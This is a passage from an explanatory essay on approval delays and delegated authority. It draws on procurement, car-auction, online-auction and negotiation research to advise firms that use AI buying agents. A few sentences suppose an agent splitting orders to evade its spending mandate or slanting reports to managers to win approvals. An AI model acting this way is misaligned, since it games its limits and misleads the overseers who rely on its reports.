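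AI agents can also refer too many decisions to humans, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found with two language models. Before raising the limits of an agent that keeps asking for approval, or hiring another approver, a firm should therefore check whether the agent already had enough information to decide correctly.

Paravisini and Schoar see their result as the first direct confirmation of Garicano's prediction that easier access to information lets workers solve more problems without their managers. Fewer referrals could also shorten the wait for the requests that still reach a manager. In the earlier queueing example with ten requests an hour, 48 percent fewer referrals would cut the average time to an answer from 30 minutes to about nine.

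The trial can't show whether quicker decisions saved any loans. In the group without scores, 83 percent of the applications that committees decided themselves ended in a loan, compared with 73 percent of those they referred or sent back for more information. The applications they referred or sent back were harder cases, so delay explains at most part of that gap. Even if delay explained the whole gap, moving another 4.6 percent of applications to an immediate decision would have increased the share that ended in a loan by only about half a percentage point. Paravisini and Schoar estimate that this share rose by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly five points either way. Detecting a half-point effect reliably would take around 200,000 applications, most of a year's business for the whole bank.

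## What does procurement show about waiting for sign-off?

The Colombian trial sped up decisions by giving committees better information. A larger experiment, run with the provincial government in Punjab, Pakistan, reduced the approver's power instead. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) reports that procurement officers who were allowed to buy with less approval paid about 9 percent less for the same goods. Auditors there gave their approval after the seller had delivered, so a slow answer could not make an accepted offer lapse, though it could still lead sellers to charge more.

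### How a school in Punjab buys pens

A typical purchase takes five steps. A teacher asks for pens. The procurement officer approves the request, collects quotes (usually three) and orders from the cheapest seller. The seller delivers, and the officer checks the goods. The officer then sends the paperwork to the district office of the Accountant General, a federal agency that audits spending. An auditor there either approves the payment and issues the seller a cheque, or asks for more documents.

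That last step gives the auditor power, because the seller has already delivered the pens and won't be paid until the auditor is satisfied. Budgets also lapse at the end of June, so an auditor who keeps asking for documents can delay an officer until the money is about to expire.

Officers had more reason to please the auditor than to find a low price. In a survey, more of them said incomplete paperwork would badly damage their careers than said overpaying would. Prices for similar items varied enormously. Some offices paid 3.50 rupees for pens worth about 25 rupees, and others paid 115.

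### Less approval for some, bonuses for others

Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 of them took part. One group got more autonomy, one got bonuses, one got both, and one carried on as before.

Each officer given more autonomy received 100,000 rupees in cash, about $1,000 or a tenth of an average office's budget, to spend without the auditor's prior approval. For all other purchases, the finance department sent out a fixed list of the documents an auditor could demand. The auditor still had to approve those payments but could no longer add requirements.

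The bonuses rewarded value for money. A committee ranked the officers in that group twice a year. The top 7.5 percent earned two months' extra salary, the next 22.5 percent earned one month's, the next 45 percent earned half a month's, and the rest got nothing.

The study covered 26 districts and more than 20,000 purchases of 25 common goods, such as printer paper, soap and light bulbs. Officers entered the details of each item in an online system so the researchers could compare prices for the same kind of pen or paper. Survey teams visited randomly chosen offices to check the entries.

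Giving officers autonomy lowered prices by 8 to 9 percent, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14 percent. Officers did not switch to cheaper varieties. Bonuses alone lowered prices by 2 or 3 percent, which could easily be chance, and adding bonuses to autonomy brought no further saving.

The effects behind these averages varied widely between districts. Bandiera and colleagues measured how slow each district's auditors were by the share of purchases they had approved in June, the last month of the financial year, before the autonomy treatment began. Autonomy had no effect on prices where that share was below 22 percent, but lowered them by up to 20 percent where auditors were slowest. By contrast, bonuses lowered prices where auditors were quick, by 6 to 11 percent depending on the estimation method. They had no effect where auditors left about half of their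 approvals until June and officers could do little to earn a bonus while their purchases were stuck.

The comparison between quick and slow auditors is weaker evidence than the overall result because the researchers had not planned it before the experiment and nobody assigned auditors to districts at random. Districts with slow auditors did not differ noticeably in population, poverty, health or education, but they may have differed in other ways.

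### How a wait becomes a higher price

A seller who expects to wait months for payment has to finance the goods in the meantime and will add that cost to the quote. If a carrier borrows at 12 percent a year and the furniture maker takes 60 days to approve its invoices, the carrier needs to charge about $47 more on a $2,400 load to cover the interest. A count of lost deals would miss this cost because no offer expires.

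Late payment alone probably doesn't explain the savings in Punjab. Cash covered only about a tenth of an average office's spending. For faster payment on that tenth to save 8.5 percent of the whole budget, sellers would have to charge 185 rupees on six months' credit for something they sold at 100 rupees in cash. Bandiera and colleagues calculate that this implies an interest rate of 242 percent a year, far above market rates. Their calculation leaves out any time that the list of documents saved on the other nine tenths of spending. If autonomy had cut six months from every purchase, an interest rate of about 19 percent a year would explain the savings, but the actual time saved was almost certainly much smaller.

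Officers with more autonomy also spent 16 percent more time on procurement overall, and less of it negotiating with auditors. They cared less about whether a seller could offer credit or help get a purchase past the auditor, which left them freer to choose on price and quality. In districts with slow auditors, the extra time and any other changes that came with it accounted for about 62 percent of the fall in prices. An AI buying agent would not work harder because its owner trusted it more, so a firm that copied the reform should not expect all of this gain. The firm might still get more quotes by paying faster, since slow payment puts off sellers who cannot afford to wait.

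The data on completed purchases do not include sellers who never quote, who are the nearest thing to lost deals in procurement. Still, if slow approval had often stopped offices from buying what they needed, they should have bought more when given more autonomy. But neither the quantities they bought nor the share of their budget they spent changed noticeably.

### Slow auditors or self-interested ones?

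Autonomy shortened the longest waits, but only in districts with slow auditors. Purchases from July and August became less likely to wait until the following June. But the reform also gave auditors less say over payments, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of faster answers from the benefit of weaker auditors.

Some auditors may have delayed approvals to extract bribes. Bandiera and colleagues asked officers in the comparison group why government offices got poor value. One of the three most important reasons they gave was that auditors' rules were unclear and approval required inside connections or "speed money". The other two were late budgets and too little cash for quick purchases. According to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the study, the researchers take no position on whether corruption or laziness caused the delays.

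Bandiera and colleagues model what happens to a purchase when the officer, the auditor or both fail to act in the public's interest. They treat the officer and the auditor alike, because either can raise the price. They chose the prices in this table as illustrations, with 100 as the lowest price a seller would accept.

| | No prior approval | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
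| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good auditor lowers the price by 10 when the officer is bad. A bad auditor raises it by 35 when the officer is good. When both are bad, the auditor still raises it by 15, because two people now take a share or waste time. If half of all officers are bad, prior approval lowers the average price only when fewer than one auditor in six is bad. If every officer is bad, that limit rises to two in five.

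A manager who approves an AI agent's purchases seldom wants a bribe from the supplier and has some stake in avoiding losses for the firm. The very large savings under the worst auditors are therefore a poor forecast for a private firm. But a manager can still be slow or ask for needless documents, and the model shows why a firm should compare the manager's faults with the agent's before adding an approval step.

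The kind of goods also matters. When two offices buy the same printer paper, their prices are easy to compare, and there is little risk of getting the quality wrong. Bandiera and colleagues leave open how autonomy would affect complex purchases, where a careless officer could save money by accepting something worse.

### Freedom to choose the supplier

Other governments have given their buyers a different kind of freedom, to decide which firms may bid. In 2011 Hungary allowed public bodies to skip open auctions for contracts they expected to be worth less than 25 million forints, about $90,000, and invite as few as three firms instead. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) estimated that this raised prices by 6 to 8 percent and led buyers to choose firms that were 10 to 12 percent less productive.

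Much of the 32 percent productivity gap between contracts on either side of the limit arose because buyers who set a contract's expected value just low enough to avoid an auction tended to pick less productive firms anyway. Szucs used contracts from before the reform to correct for this. When a firm with ties to the governing party took part, buyers were willing to give up an extra 25 percentage points of the contract's value to get under the limit. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), also finds higher prices, less productive contractors and an advantage for connected firms.

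An AI agent might learn a similar trick without any corrupt motive. If its owner judges it by how many purchases it completes without a referral, it could split a $4,000 order into two of $2,000 to stay within its mandate. A cap on total spending with each supplier would catch this.

Hungary might have done better with a lower limit than with none. In Szucs's simulations, the best limit was about 6 million forints, or $21,000. Buyers who wanted to favour a particular firm had to shrink their contracts to qualify, so a low limit reduced the money that went to badly chosen firms.

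The Hungarian figures do not directly measure delay. Szucs notes that open auctions usually take longer and cost more to run, but the estimates leave out the value of the time saved by avoiding them, for which a buyer in a hurry might be willing to pay 6 percent more.

Italian buyers seem to have done less harm with similar freedom. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2013) examines public works contracts valued near €300,000. Below that limit, officials could more easily restrict who was invited to bid. The study focuses on buildings because road contracts clustered just under the limit. This was probably because a road project is easier to split into two contracts.

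In a later summary for VoxEU, the three researchers report that buyers with more freedom were more likely to hire the same firm repeatedly. The number of bidders, the winning discounts and the cost overruns did not change, and repeat winners finished their work faster. This suggests that officials were often returning to reliable builders rather than showing favouritism. Among contracts very close to the limit, more freedom appeared to shorten the works, but in the main sample it did not. These times run from the award to the finished building, so they do not measure how long anyone waited for approval.

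Another Italian study, *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (2018), is less favourable. It found that after a reform widened officials' discretion over municipal works, more contracts went to firms with a local politician among their managers or shareholders, and the winning firms were less productive. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) helps explain the mixed results. It used confidential records of corruption investigations and found that negotiated contracts were linked to corruption only when officials invited fewer bidders than the rules required or used discretionary criteria to choose the winner. A firm could likewise let its AI agent choose suppliers freely but require a minimum number of quotes, which software can collect in seconds.

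### Do strict rules help where buyers are weak?

Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022), in *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, asked more than 1,200 professionals in 187 countries how a public body would procure a $2.5 million road resurfacing project. Countries with stricter laws did not get better results overall. Using education as a proxy for government capability, the study found that stricter laws were associated with better results in countries with below-median education and with equal or worse results in the others.

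Their explanation is that a rule against excluding bidders stops corrupt officials from shutting out good firms, but also stops honest officials from rejecting bad ones. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because it is correlational and the difference between the two groups of countries was not statistically significant. The study's quality score also combines time to completion with cost overruns and poor work, so it cannot show the effect of delay alone.

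Pakistan is in the group where stricter laws went with better results, yet Punjab saved money by loosening control. These findings are compatible because they concern different controls. Bosio and colleagues measured mainly how freely officials can choose a supplier and change a contract. Punjab kept its rules on collecting quotes and documenting purchases, and removed only some of the auditor's power to hold up payment. Similarly, an AI agent could be allowed to buy from a list of approved suppliers without waiting, which is different from allowing it to ignore the list.

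### Checks after the purchase

Officers in Punjab who paid in cash still had to keep the same documents, and auditors could examine them after the financial year ended. An officer under investigation could not get a promotion, and serious cases could lead to dismissal or criminal charges. The experiment therefore compares approval before a purchase with a check afterwards, and gives no evidence about buying without any check.

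An auditor who reviews a purchase afterwards cannot block it, so an officer has less reason to pay a bribe to get it through. Bandiera and colleagues checked whether autonomy led some officers to pay absurd prices before anyone noticed, and found that it lowered prices among the most expensive purchases too.

A later check can't threaten a software agent's career, but finance could review a random sample of its purchases each week and lower its spending limit if it overpays. The agent could still lose whatever it can spend between reviews. A cap like Punjab's limit on cash therefore matters as much as the audit, since a weekly review would have come far too late for Knight Capital.

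A later check is most valuable when the firm can undo a bad purchase. Asking first about the discounted oak was worth $80 if the offer was still open after the wait, and accepting without asking was worth $50. Suppose instead that the agent buys at once, the production manager inspects the boards on delivery, and the firm can return a bad lot at a total cost of $30. Buying at once is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = $74, so asking first is better only if the offer has more than a 92.5 percent chance of still being open after the wait. When the firm can't undo a purchase, as with a truck that has already driven to Denver, a later check can only improve the next one.

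## What do auctions show when the seller has to be telephoned?

At wholesale car auctions in the United States, the seller often has to approve the price before there is a deal, whereas in Punjab approval came after the seller had delivered. Someone may have to telephone the seller while the buyer waits. About 15 million used cars a year pass through these auctions. The buyers are used-car dealers, and the sellers are other dealers or large institutions such as banks, rental companies and manufacturers.

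*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) examines about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010. Unusually, the records cover failed negotiations as well as completed sales.

### From the auction lane to the telephone

Before the sale, the seller gives the auction house a secret reserve price, the lowest price at which it may sell the car without asking the seller. Bidding takes 30 to 90 seconds. The highest bidder gets the car if the bid reaches the reserve. Otherwise, the bidder can walk away or let the bid stand as an opening offer.

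An auction house employee then takes that offer to the seller, in person if the seller is there and otherwise by telephone. The seller can accept, refuse or ask for more, and asking for more means another call to the buyer. The calls are typically two to three hours apart, so a few rounds of haggling can fill a working day.

When the seller is absent and the bid is far below the reserve, the auctioneer may refuse it without calling the seller. This saves a call that would probably be pointless, but if the seller would have accepted, they lose a sale without hearing of the offer. The auction house also discourages buyers and sellers who are both present from haggling on the spot, because that would hold up the next car and might tempt them to settle privately and avoid the fees.

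Some auction companies stop the buyer from withdrawing during the wait. Manheim's *National Offer Policy* (2026) lets the auctioneer treat the highest bid as an offer that binds the buyer until close of business that day, or until noon on the next business day at a few locations. A counteroffer from the seller releases the buyer, and Manheim can also cancel the offer. If the seller accepts after the deadline, the buyer can still agree but doesn't have to. The auction houses in Larsen's data may have had different rules.

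Under such a rule, the seller gets time to answer without having to negotiate for it. The wait is a disadvantage for the buyer, because a dealer who needs one car may not know until the evening whether to look for another.

### Most sellers accept or refuse at once

Dealers offered 133,523 of the cars in Larsen's data for sale. The bidding reached the reserve in about 12,600 cases, and the highest bidder declined to negotiate in about 1,600. The table, calculated from Larsen's figures, covers the first three answers in the other 119,291 cases.

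| Who answers | Cases | Accepts | Ends the talks | Makes a counteroffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, to the highest bid | 119,291 | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| Buyer, to the seller's counteroffer | 19,583 | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| Seller, to the buyer's new offer | 4,939 | 39% | 20% | 41% |

About 84 percent of the negotiations ended with the seller's first answer, which produced 94 percent of all agreements. The pattern was nearly the same for cars from large institutions, where figures in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* (Larsen and Zhang, 2021) imply that about 85 percent of negotiations ended at that point.

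Buyers rarely accepted a counteroffer. Only 23 percent of the sellers who made one eventually sold the car in that negotiation, for about $380 more than the original bid on average. With those odds, a seller who would gain more than about $110 from the original bid would do better on average to accept it. Asking for only a little more would presumably improve the odds, but a manager who answers an AI agent's request with "try for less" takes a similar risk of losing the deal.

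Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021) note in *Intermediaries in Bargaining* that most sellers decide on the highest bid immediately after the auction, without a call. An employee on the telephone could have influenced that decision in only about 20 percent of sales, so the first row is not mainly a record of people waiting by the telephone.

Three in five failed negotiations over dealers' cars ended when the seller, or the auctioneer on the seller's behalf, refused the first bid. Faster calls would have saved few of those sales. Delay is a more plausible cause when the buyer walked away from a counteroffer, but in those cases the seller also wanted more than anyone had bid.

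### Deals that both sides should have wanted

About 35 percent of the negotiations failed. In some of them, the buyer valued the car less than the seller did, so nothing was lost. Larsen had to estimate what the cars were worth to each side to find out how many failures were real losses.

Bidding stops when the second-highest bidder drops out, so a large number of final prices shows how much dealers are willing to pay. The sellers' answers show less precisely how much they value their cars. A seller who accepts $6,000 presumably values the car at $6,000 or less, and one who refuses and ends the talks values it at $6,000 or more. A seller who makes a counteroffer could value it at more or less than $6,000, so Larsen's results are ranges.

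Between 17 and 24 percent of all negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These were more than half of all failures, except that the low estimate for dealers' cars is just under half. The failures and the costs of bargaining used up 17 to 23 percent of the possible gains on dealers' cars, or $422 to $1,139 per negotiation, and 12 to 20 percent on cars from large institutions. By comparison, the buyer and seller together pay the auction house about $300 in fees per car, according to Larsen (2019), in *The losses from failed negotiations*.

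Some loss is unavoidable when neither side knows what the car is worth to the other. A buyer who would pay $8,000 has a reason to act like one who would pay only $7,000. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary bargaining procedure can then complete every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. But Larsen estimates that even the best possible procedure would have lost only $9 to $59 per negotiation on dealers' cars for this reason, and the rest of the loss came from how people bargained.

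Larsen can't say how much of that remainder was due to waiting. Making offers in turn may be wasteful in itself, or the traders may have settled into wasteful habits. The ideal procedure may also be too complicated to run. Larsen's model includes a fixed cost for each offer but leaves out the hours between calls.

Suppose a seller would take $6,000 for a car, a buyer would pay $6,500, and the bidding stops at $5,800. The seller asks for $6,900, hoping to meet in the middle, but the buyer decides they are too far apart and leaves. This deal would have failed even if the two had been negotiating in the same room. Now suppose the seller asks for only $6,300, but by the time the auction employee calls the buyer with the counteroffer, the buyer has found a similar car elsewhere. The records list both cases as a buyer who walked away from a counteroffer.

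Comparing present and absent sellers would help to separate the two, but no one appears to have published such a comparison. Dealers who attend the auction may be keener to sell, so researchers could compare the same seller on days when they attended and days when they didn't. They could also use delays unrelated to the car, since the room where employees make their calls gets very busy for several hours a week. NBER hosts a public version of Larsen's data, which includes every offer and counteroffer.

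### Who makes the call

Larsen, Lu and Zhang studied the employees who carry offers between the two sides. Their data cover 78,950 negotiations handled by 119 people, each with at least 50 negotiations. The average negotiation lasted about six hours, but one in ten ended within 20 minutes and one in ten took nearly 20 hours or more.

The employee on the telephone made a large difference. An employee at the 75th percentile was about 22 percentage points more likely to close a deal than one at the 25th. If all employees had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap of about six points. Assignment wasn't fully random, and better employees tended to get negotiations with higher bids and lower reserves. The 22-point figure adjusts for this and for the type of car and the identity of the buyer and seller. Without those adjustments, the gap is 35 points.

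The employees' results differed mainly at the first answer.

| | Least successful third | Middle third | Most successful third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer was a yes | 34% | 51% | 67% |
| Talks continued if it wasn't | 64% | 59% | 40% |
| Negotiation ended in a deal | 47% | 59% | 70% |

If the least successful third had matched the most successful third on first answers alone, they would have closed about 73 percent of their deals. Their longer negotiations didn't make up for the missing early agreements. Zhang told the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that "getting your seller to accept the price fast and up front" works best.

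Larsen and colleagues measured how many rounds people needed but did not test whether an earlier first call closed more deals, so their results don't show that quick calls save deals. A negotiation that ends with the first answer is short because the seller said yes, whether the employee called after five minutes or three hours.

The timing figures in *Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020), an earlier version of the study, have the same problem. Employees who had been in the job twice as long closed about six percentage points more deals and finished about 68 minutes sooner, but experience could have produced both results. Female employees needed slightly fewer offers than male employees and may have finished sooner, but they closed no more deals, so finishing quickly doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

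One employee described a trick that may explain part of the skill. A seller was willing to take $3,200, but the employee told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600. When the buyer refused to pay more than $3,200, the employee told each side that the other had agreed, so both could believe they had set the price.

Employees have a reason to do this because the auction house earns most of its fees only when a car sells. Larsen and colleagues found no clear effect on prices, so the extra agreements don't seem to have reduced what sellers received per car. But a firm that judges its AI agent by how many offers managers approve gives the agent a similar reason to slant what it tells those managers.

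### Leaving a maximum with the software

An absent bidder in an online auction doesn't need to be telephoned. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels describe the system eBay and Amazon used around 2000. Bidders entered the most they would pay, and the software then bid for them, raising the price only as far as needed to keep them ahead.

Suppose the furniture maker enters a maximum of $500 for a used band saw. If the only rival's maximum is $430 and bids rise in steps of $5, the furniture maker gets the saw for $435. If the rival's maximum were $520, the software would stop bidding at $500 and the furniture maker would lose the saw, which it didn't want at a higher price.

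The firm can safely enter its full reservation value because the rival's bid determines what it pays. In a negotiation, a carrier that learned the buying agent could go up to $2,700 would ask for $2,700. The main danger in an auction is a dishonest seller who places fake bids to push the price up towards the firm's maximum.

The reserve prices at the car auctions were much less reliable as limits. When dealers accepted a highest bid that was below their reserve, the reserve averaged $7,132 and the bid $6,003. About 87 percent of the dealers' cars that sold did so only after bidding had fallen short of the reserve. If the auction houses had treated the reserves as final, those sales would not have happened.

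Sellers would presumably have set lower reserves if they had known that nobody would phone them about bids below the reserve. A firm's price limits for an AI agent may also be tight because managers expect to be asked about any deal above them. If the firm stops referrals to save time but keeps the same limits, the agent will turn down deals that the managers would have approved. Before making the change, the firm can check how far above the limit its managers usually approve deals.

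A maximum bid set in advance also can't reflect what the bidder learns during the auction. When a known expert bids on an antique, other bidders may conclude that it is genuine and worth more than they thought. Someone who left a maximum the day before couldn't use that information unless they came back to change their bid.

### Bids in the last minute

Many bidders ignored the sites' advice to enter their maximum early. Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions on eBay, which ended at a fixed time, with 240 on Amazon, where an auction continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On eBay, 89 of the auctions had a bid in the last minute, compared with only one on Amazon.

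Late bidding makes sense when the deadline is fixed. Some people enter a low bid and raise it each time someone outbids them, and a bid in the last few seconds leaves them no time to respond. Experts can also wait so that their bids don't tip off others. On Amazon, a late bid only extended the auction. Experienced bidders bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they had learned to respond to each site's rules.

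*An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) found in controlled experiments that the ending rule was enough to produce the difference, even if the two sites didn't attract different kinds of people.

People who wait until the last minute to bid sometimes fail to bid in time. One service that placed last-second bids for its customers reported that 4.5 percent of those bids failed to get through in September 2000. Roth and Ockenfels also surveyed eBay users who had bid in the last minute, about 70 of whom replied. Of these, 86 percent had at least once started a bid that didn't arrive before the auction closed. About 90 percent said that something sometimes came up and kept them from bidding at all. Respondents typically estimated that each problem happened one time in ten.

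If both risks are one in ten, a late bid gets through 81 percent of the time. The furniture maker would gain $65 from the band saw by entering its maximum early. To do as well by waiting, it would need to gain about $80 when its bid got through, so late bidding would have to lower the price by at least $15. *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2006) analyses a model in which very late bids may fail, but bidders can still gain by waiting because their rivals' late bids may fail too. As in Ma and Manove's model of bargaining before a deadline, people can knowingly risk their offer arriving too late.

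Faster connections have probably reduced the number of bids that fail in transit since 2000, but a person who must approve each bid can still be unavailable. If a rival outbids the agent ten seconds before a fixed deadline, no manager can answer in time. Amazon's rule would have given the manager ten minutes. Only about 27 percent of answers would arrive that quickly, based on the curve fitted earlier to email replies. The firm would therefore usually do better to set its maximum bid before the auction starts.

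## Does a pause to consult lead to better agreements?

When a manager has ten minutes to answer, the pause could help her firm in two ways. She may make a better decision than the agent would, because she thinks for longer or knows more. The firm may also get a better price because its agent cannot make concessions without her approval. Researchers have run many experiments on thinking time, though mostly with people who paused without consulting anyone. The argument that limited authority helps a negotiator is mainly theoretical.

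### Ten minutes after an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play the game once for €10. Half of the responders answered as soon as they saw the offer. The rest spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire between seeing the offer and answering.

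None of the students offered €1 accepted it at once, but 66 percent did after the delay. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 percent. These percentages are rough because each group had only 42 pairs, and only some of those pairs involved such low offers. Even so, the overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A student who accepts €1 is €1 richer, but may not have made the better decision. Someone who refuses gives up a little money to avoid rewarding a greedy proposal, and may still think the next day that it was worth it. A firm that deals with the same carriers every week has a further reason to refuse, because carriers who learn that its manager calms down and accepts can ask for more next time. The delay changed the proposers' most profitable offer from an equal split to €1, since keeping €9 two times in three is worth about €6 on average.

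A full day's wait had less effect on people who had already answered. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran a similar game online with 1,250 participants in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*. Proposers could offer an even split of ten euros, or keep eight and offer two. A day after answering, each responder got an email offering the chance to change their mind. Some participants played for cash, and others for lottery tickets that were worth the same on average but could win €500, to imitate a high-stakes negotiation.

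| What responders played for | Responders offered two out of ten | Refused at first | Refused a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| Cash | 94 | 42.6% | 39.4% |

In the lottery group, 11 people switched from no to yes and three switched from yes to no. In the cash group, the numbers were nine and six. Oechssler and colleagues call the lottery result significant, but they tested only for a fall in refusals. In a test for a change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

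The smaller effect may arise because people are reluctant to change a decision. The students in Grimm and Mengel's study had not committed to an answer before the wait began. A firm that wants its manager to cool off should therefore probably show her the offer some time before asking for a decision, which is hard when the truck is on hold for 20 minutes.

### What people think about during a break

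Real negotiations usually cover several terms, and a break can change how well the two sides trade one against another. In an experiment in *Take a Break! Or not?* (Harinck and De Dreu, 2008), pairs of students negotiated the sale of a car. The seller cared more about the delivery date and extras, while the buyer cared more about the warranty and radio. A pair would earn 16,800 points in total by splitting the difference on every issue, and up to 22,800 if each side gave way on the issues it cared less about.

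After five minutes, some pairs took a three-minute break to reflect on the negotiation. Others spent the break counting backwards from 3,600 in steps of 13, and the rest had no break. In a second experiment, students spent a five-minute break unscrambling sentences with either competitive words, such as "winning", or cooperative ones, such as "helpful". The table shows the share of the extra 6,000 points that the average pair found.

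| What the pair did | Share of the extra points found |
|---|---|
| First experiment: reflected | 38% |
| First experiment: counted backwards | 54% |
| First experiment: no break | 51% |
| Second experiment: competitive words | 33% |
| Second experiment: cooperative words | 52% |
| Second experiment: no break | 51% |

No kind of break was clearly better than carrying on, and reflection seems to have made things worse. Students who reflected said they became more competitive afterwards, so they had probably used the time to plan how to win. The difference between reflecting and having no break fell just short of statistical significance. The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because attempts to repeat other studies with this kind of word task have often failed. Harinck and De Dreu warn that a break may help when tempers are high. Their follow-up, *When does taking a break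 help in negotiations?* (2011), found that breaks helped pairs who were cooperative and motivated to think hard, according to the summary in *Tactical Breaks* (Herbst, Voeth and colleagues, 2018).

A manager who thinks only about the price of the truck may tell the agent to push for $2,420. If she asks what else the carrier wants, she may learn that it would rather load at 16:00, which costs her firm nothing and could be worth $80 to the carrier. The agent could encourage her to ask by listing the firm's flexible terms in its request for approval.

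Very short pauses may bring some of the benefit. In *Silence is golden* (2022), Jared Curhan and four colleagues studied silences of at least three seconds in simulated job negotiations. Walsh's *In negotiation, use silence to improve outcomes for all* reports that breakthroughs were more likely after such silences than at any other point. People may go quiet when they are about to suggest something good, so the team also told some negotiators to pause. This led to agreements worth more to the two sides combined. The negotiators who paused did not take a larger share, and their counterparts were no less satisfied. Silence did not help job candidates when the researchers had emphasised that the recruiter had higher status.

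A few seconds of silence helped, but three minutes of reflection seem to have hurt. One possible reason is that people use a short silence to think about the proposal they have just heard and a longer break to think about their strategy.

Time pressure has mixed effects too. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that negotiators in a hurry made more concessions and were more likely to agree. The effect on concessions was weaker when the opponent was inflexible. In the Bilkent experiment described earlier, however, a 90-second deadline caused many more failures, perhaps because the students disagreed about what was fair. Quick agreements may also be worse ones, which a firm would miss if it counted only closed deals. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* found that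 negotiators under time pressure thought less carefully and found fewer trades that helped both sides.

### When only one side needs the break

In most of these experiments both sides paused for the same reason, but a referral interrupts the talks because one side needs it. Herbst and colleagues came closest to testing a pause called by one side. Pairs of students negotiated by online chat over a flat and its furniture, with eight issues to settle in 45 minutes. In about two thirds of the pairs, one student had instructions to stop the talks for 15 minutes whenever they chose.

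Of the 77 pairs that had a break, 61 percent reached an agreement, compared with 51 percent of the 43 pairs that had none. Herbst and colleagues describe the difference as marginally significant, but they counted the two students in each pair separately, and both students in a pair always have the same outcome. If each pair is counted once, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

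Among pairs that reached an agreement, students who called a break scored an average of 0.50 on a scale from zero to one, and their partners averaged 0.39. Students in pairs without a break averaged 0.45, about midway between the two. The break therefore seems to have shifted value from the partner to the caller without increasing the total, though only the difference between callers and partners was statistically clear.

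The partners' negative reactions to the interruption outnumbered positive ones by 62 to 22. Even so, pairs with a break exchanged more information about what they wanted and were more willing to compromise. Nobody in this experiment consulted anyone, and the students had to call a break whether or not they needed one. An agent that explains why it has to stop might get a milder reaction.

A slow reply can also change how the other side bargains. Fong and Waisman estimate that when an eBay buyer takes twice as long to make a counteroffer, the seller is 1.3 percentage points more likely to accept it, 0.9 points more likely to refuse it, and 2.1 points less likely to propose another price. Slow buyers therefore tended to finish bargaining in fewer rounds, but they did not get clearly better prices. When sellers were slow, the main change was that buyers declined more often and made fewer counteroffers.

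Preyas Desai and Pranav Jindal's *Getting a Break in Bargaining* found that unexpected delays by sellers made a deal more likely in the laboratory, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *When Waiting Pays*. On eBay, however, slower sellers sold slightly less often, possibly because buyers there can look at other listings during a wait of several hours.

The length of a pause can also reveal a negotiator's limits. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* found that people on eBay take hours longer to accept bad offers than good ones, and hours longer to refuse good offers than bad ones. A slow refusal is therefore a sign that the offer was nearly good enough. Buyers seem not to know this, because they were less likely to make another offer to a slow seller.

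If an AI agent accepts every price up to $2,400 within a second and pauses for a manager's approval above that, a carrier can work out its limit after a few bookings. Delaying every answer would hide the limit but risk losing good offers to rivals. The agent would probably do better to keep discussing insurance or loading times while the manager decides.

### The strength of a negotiator who cannot say yes

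The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by having less freedom. If one side cannot concede more than a certain amount and the other side knows it, the other must settle within that limit or go without a deal. A government whose parliament would reject a poor treaty can hold out for better terms than one that is free to sign anything.

Suppose the carrier would take the load to Denver for $2,300 and the furniture maker would pay up to $2,700. If they split the difference, the price is $2,500. If the furniture maker's agent cannot go above $2,400 and nobody can raise that limit, they split the smaller difference and agree on $2,350, which saves the furniture maker $150.

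But on busy days the carrier will not accept less than $2,450. An agent without the limit would agree on $2,575, which saves the firm $125 compared with shipping tomorrow, but an agent with the limit would get no deal. If every day is either quiet or busy, the limit saves money overall only if more than about 45 percent of days are quiet.

A referral gives the firm less bargaining strength than a fixed limit, because the manager can approve a higher price. Suppose the carrier can take $2,400 now or hold out for $2,600, and will lose the load if the manager refuses. It would earn $100 at the lower price and $300 at the higher one, so holding out earns more on average if the chance of approval is better than one in three. A manager who approves nearly everything therefore gives her agent no extra strength. Even a strict manager gives the agent little if the carrier can still get $2,400 after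 she refuses.

The political scientist Robert Putnam described the same problem in international politics in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Diplomats who agree on a treaty also need approval at home. Putnam called the agreements that would get this approval a country's "win-set". A small win-set can help a diplomat demand more, but no treaty is possible if the two countries' win-sets do not overlap. Sometimes a diplomat agrees in good faith and then fails to get approval, and fear of this can stop the other side from making a deal.

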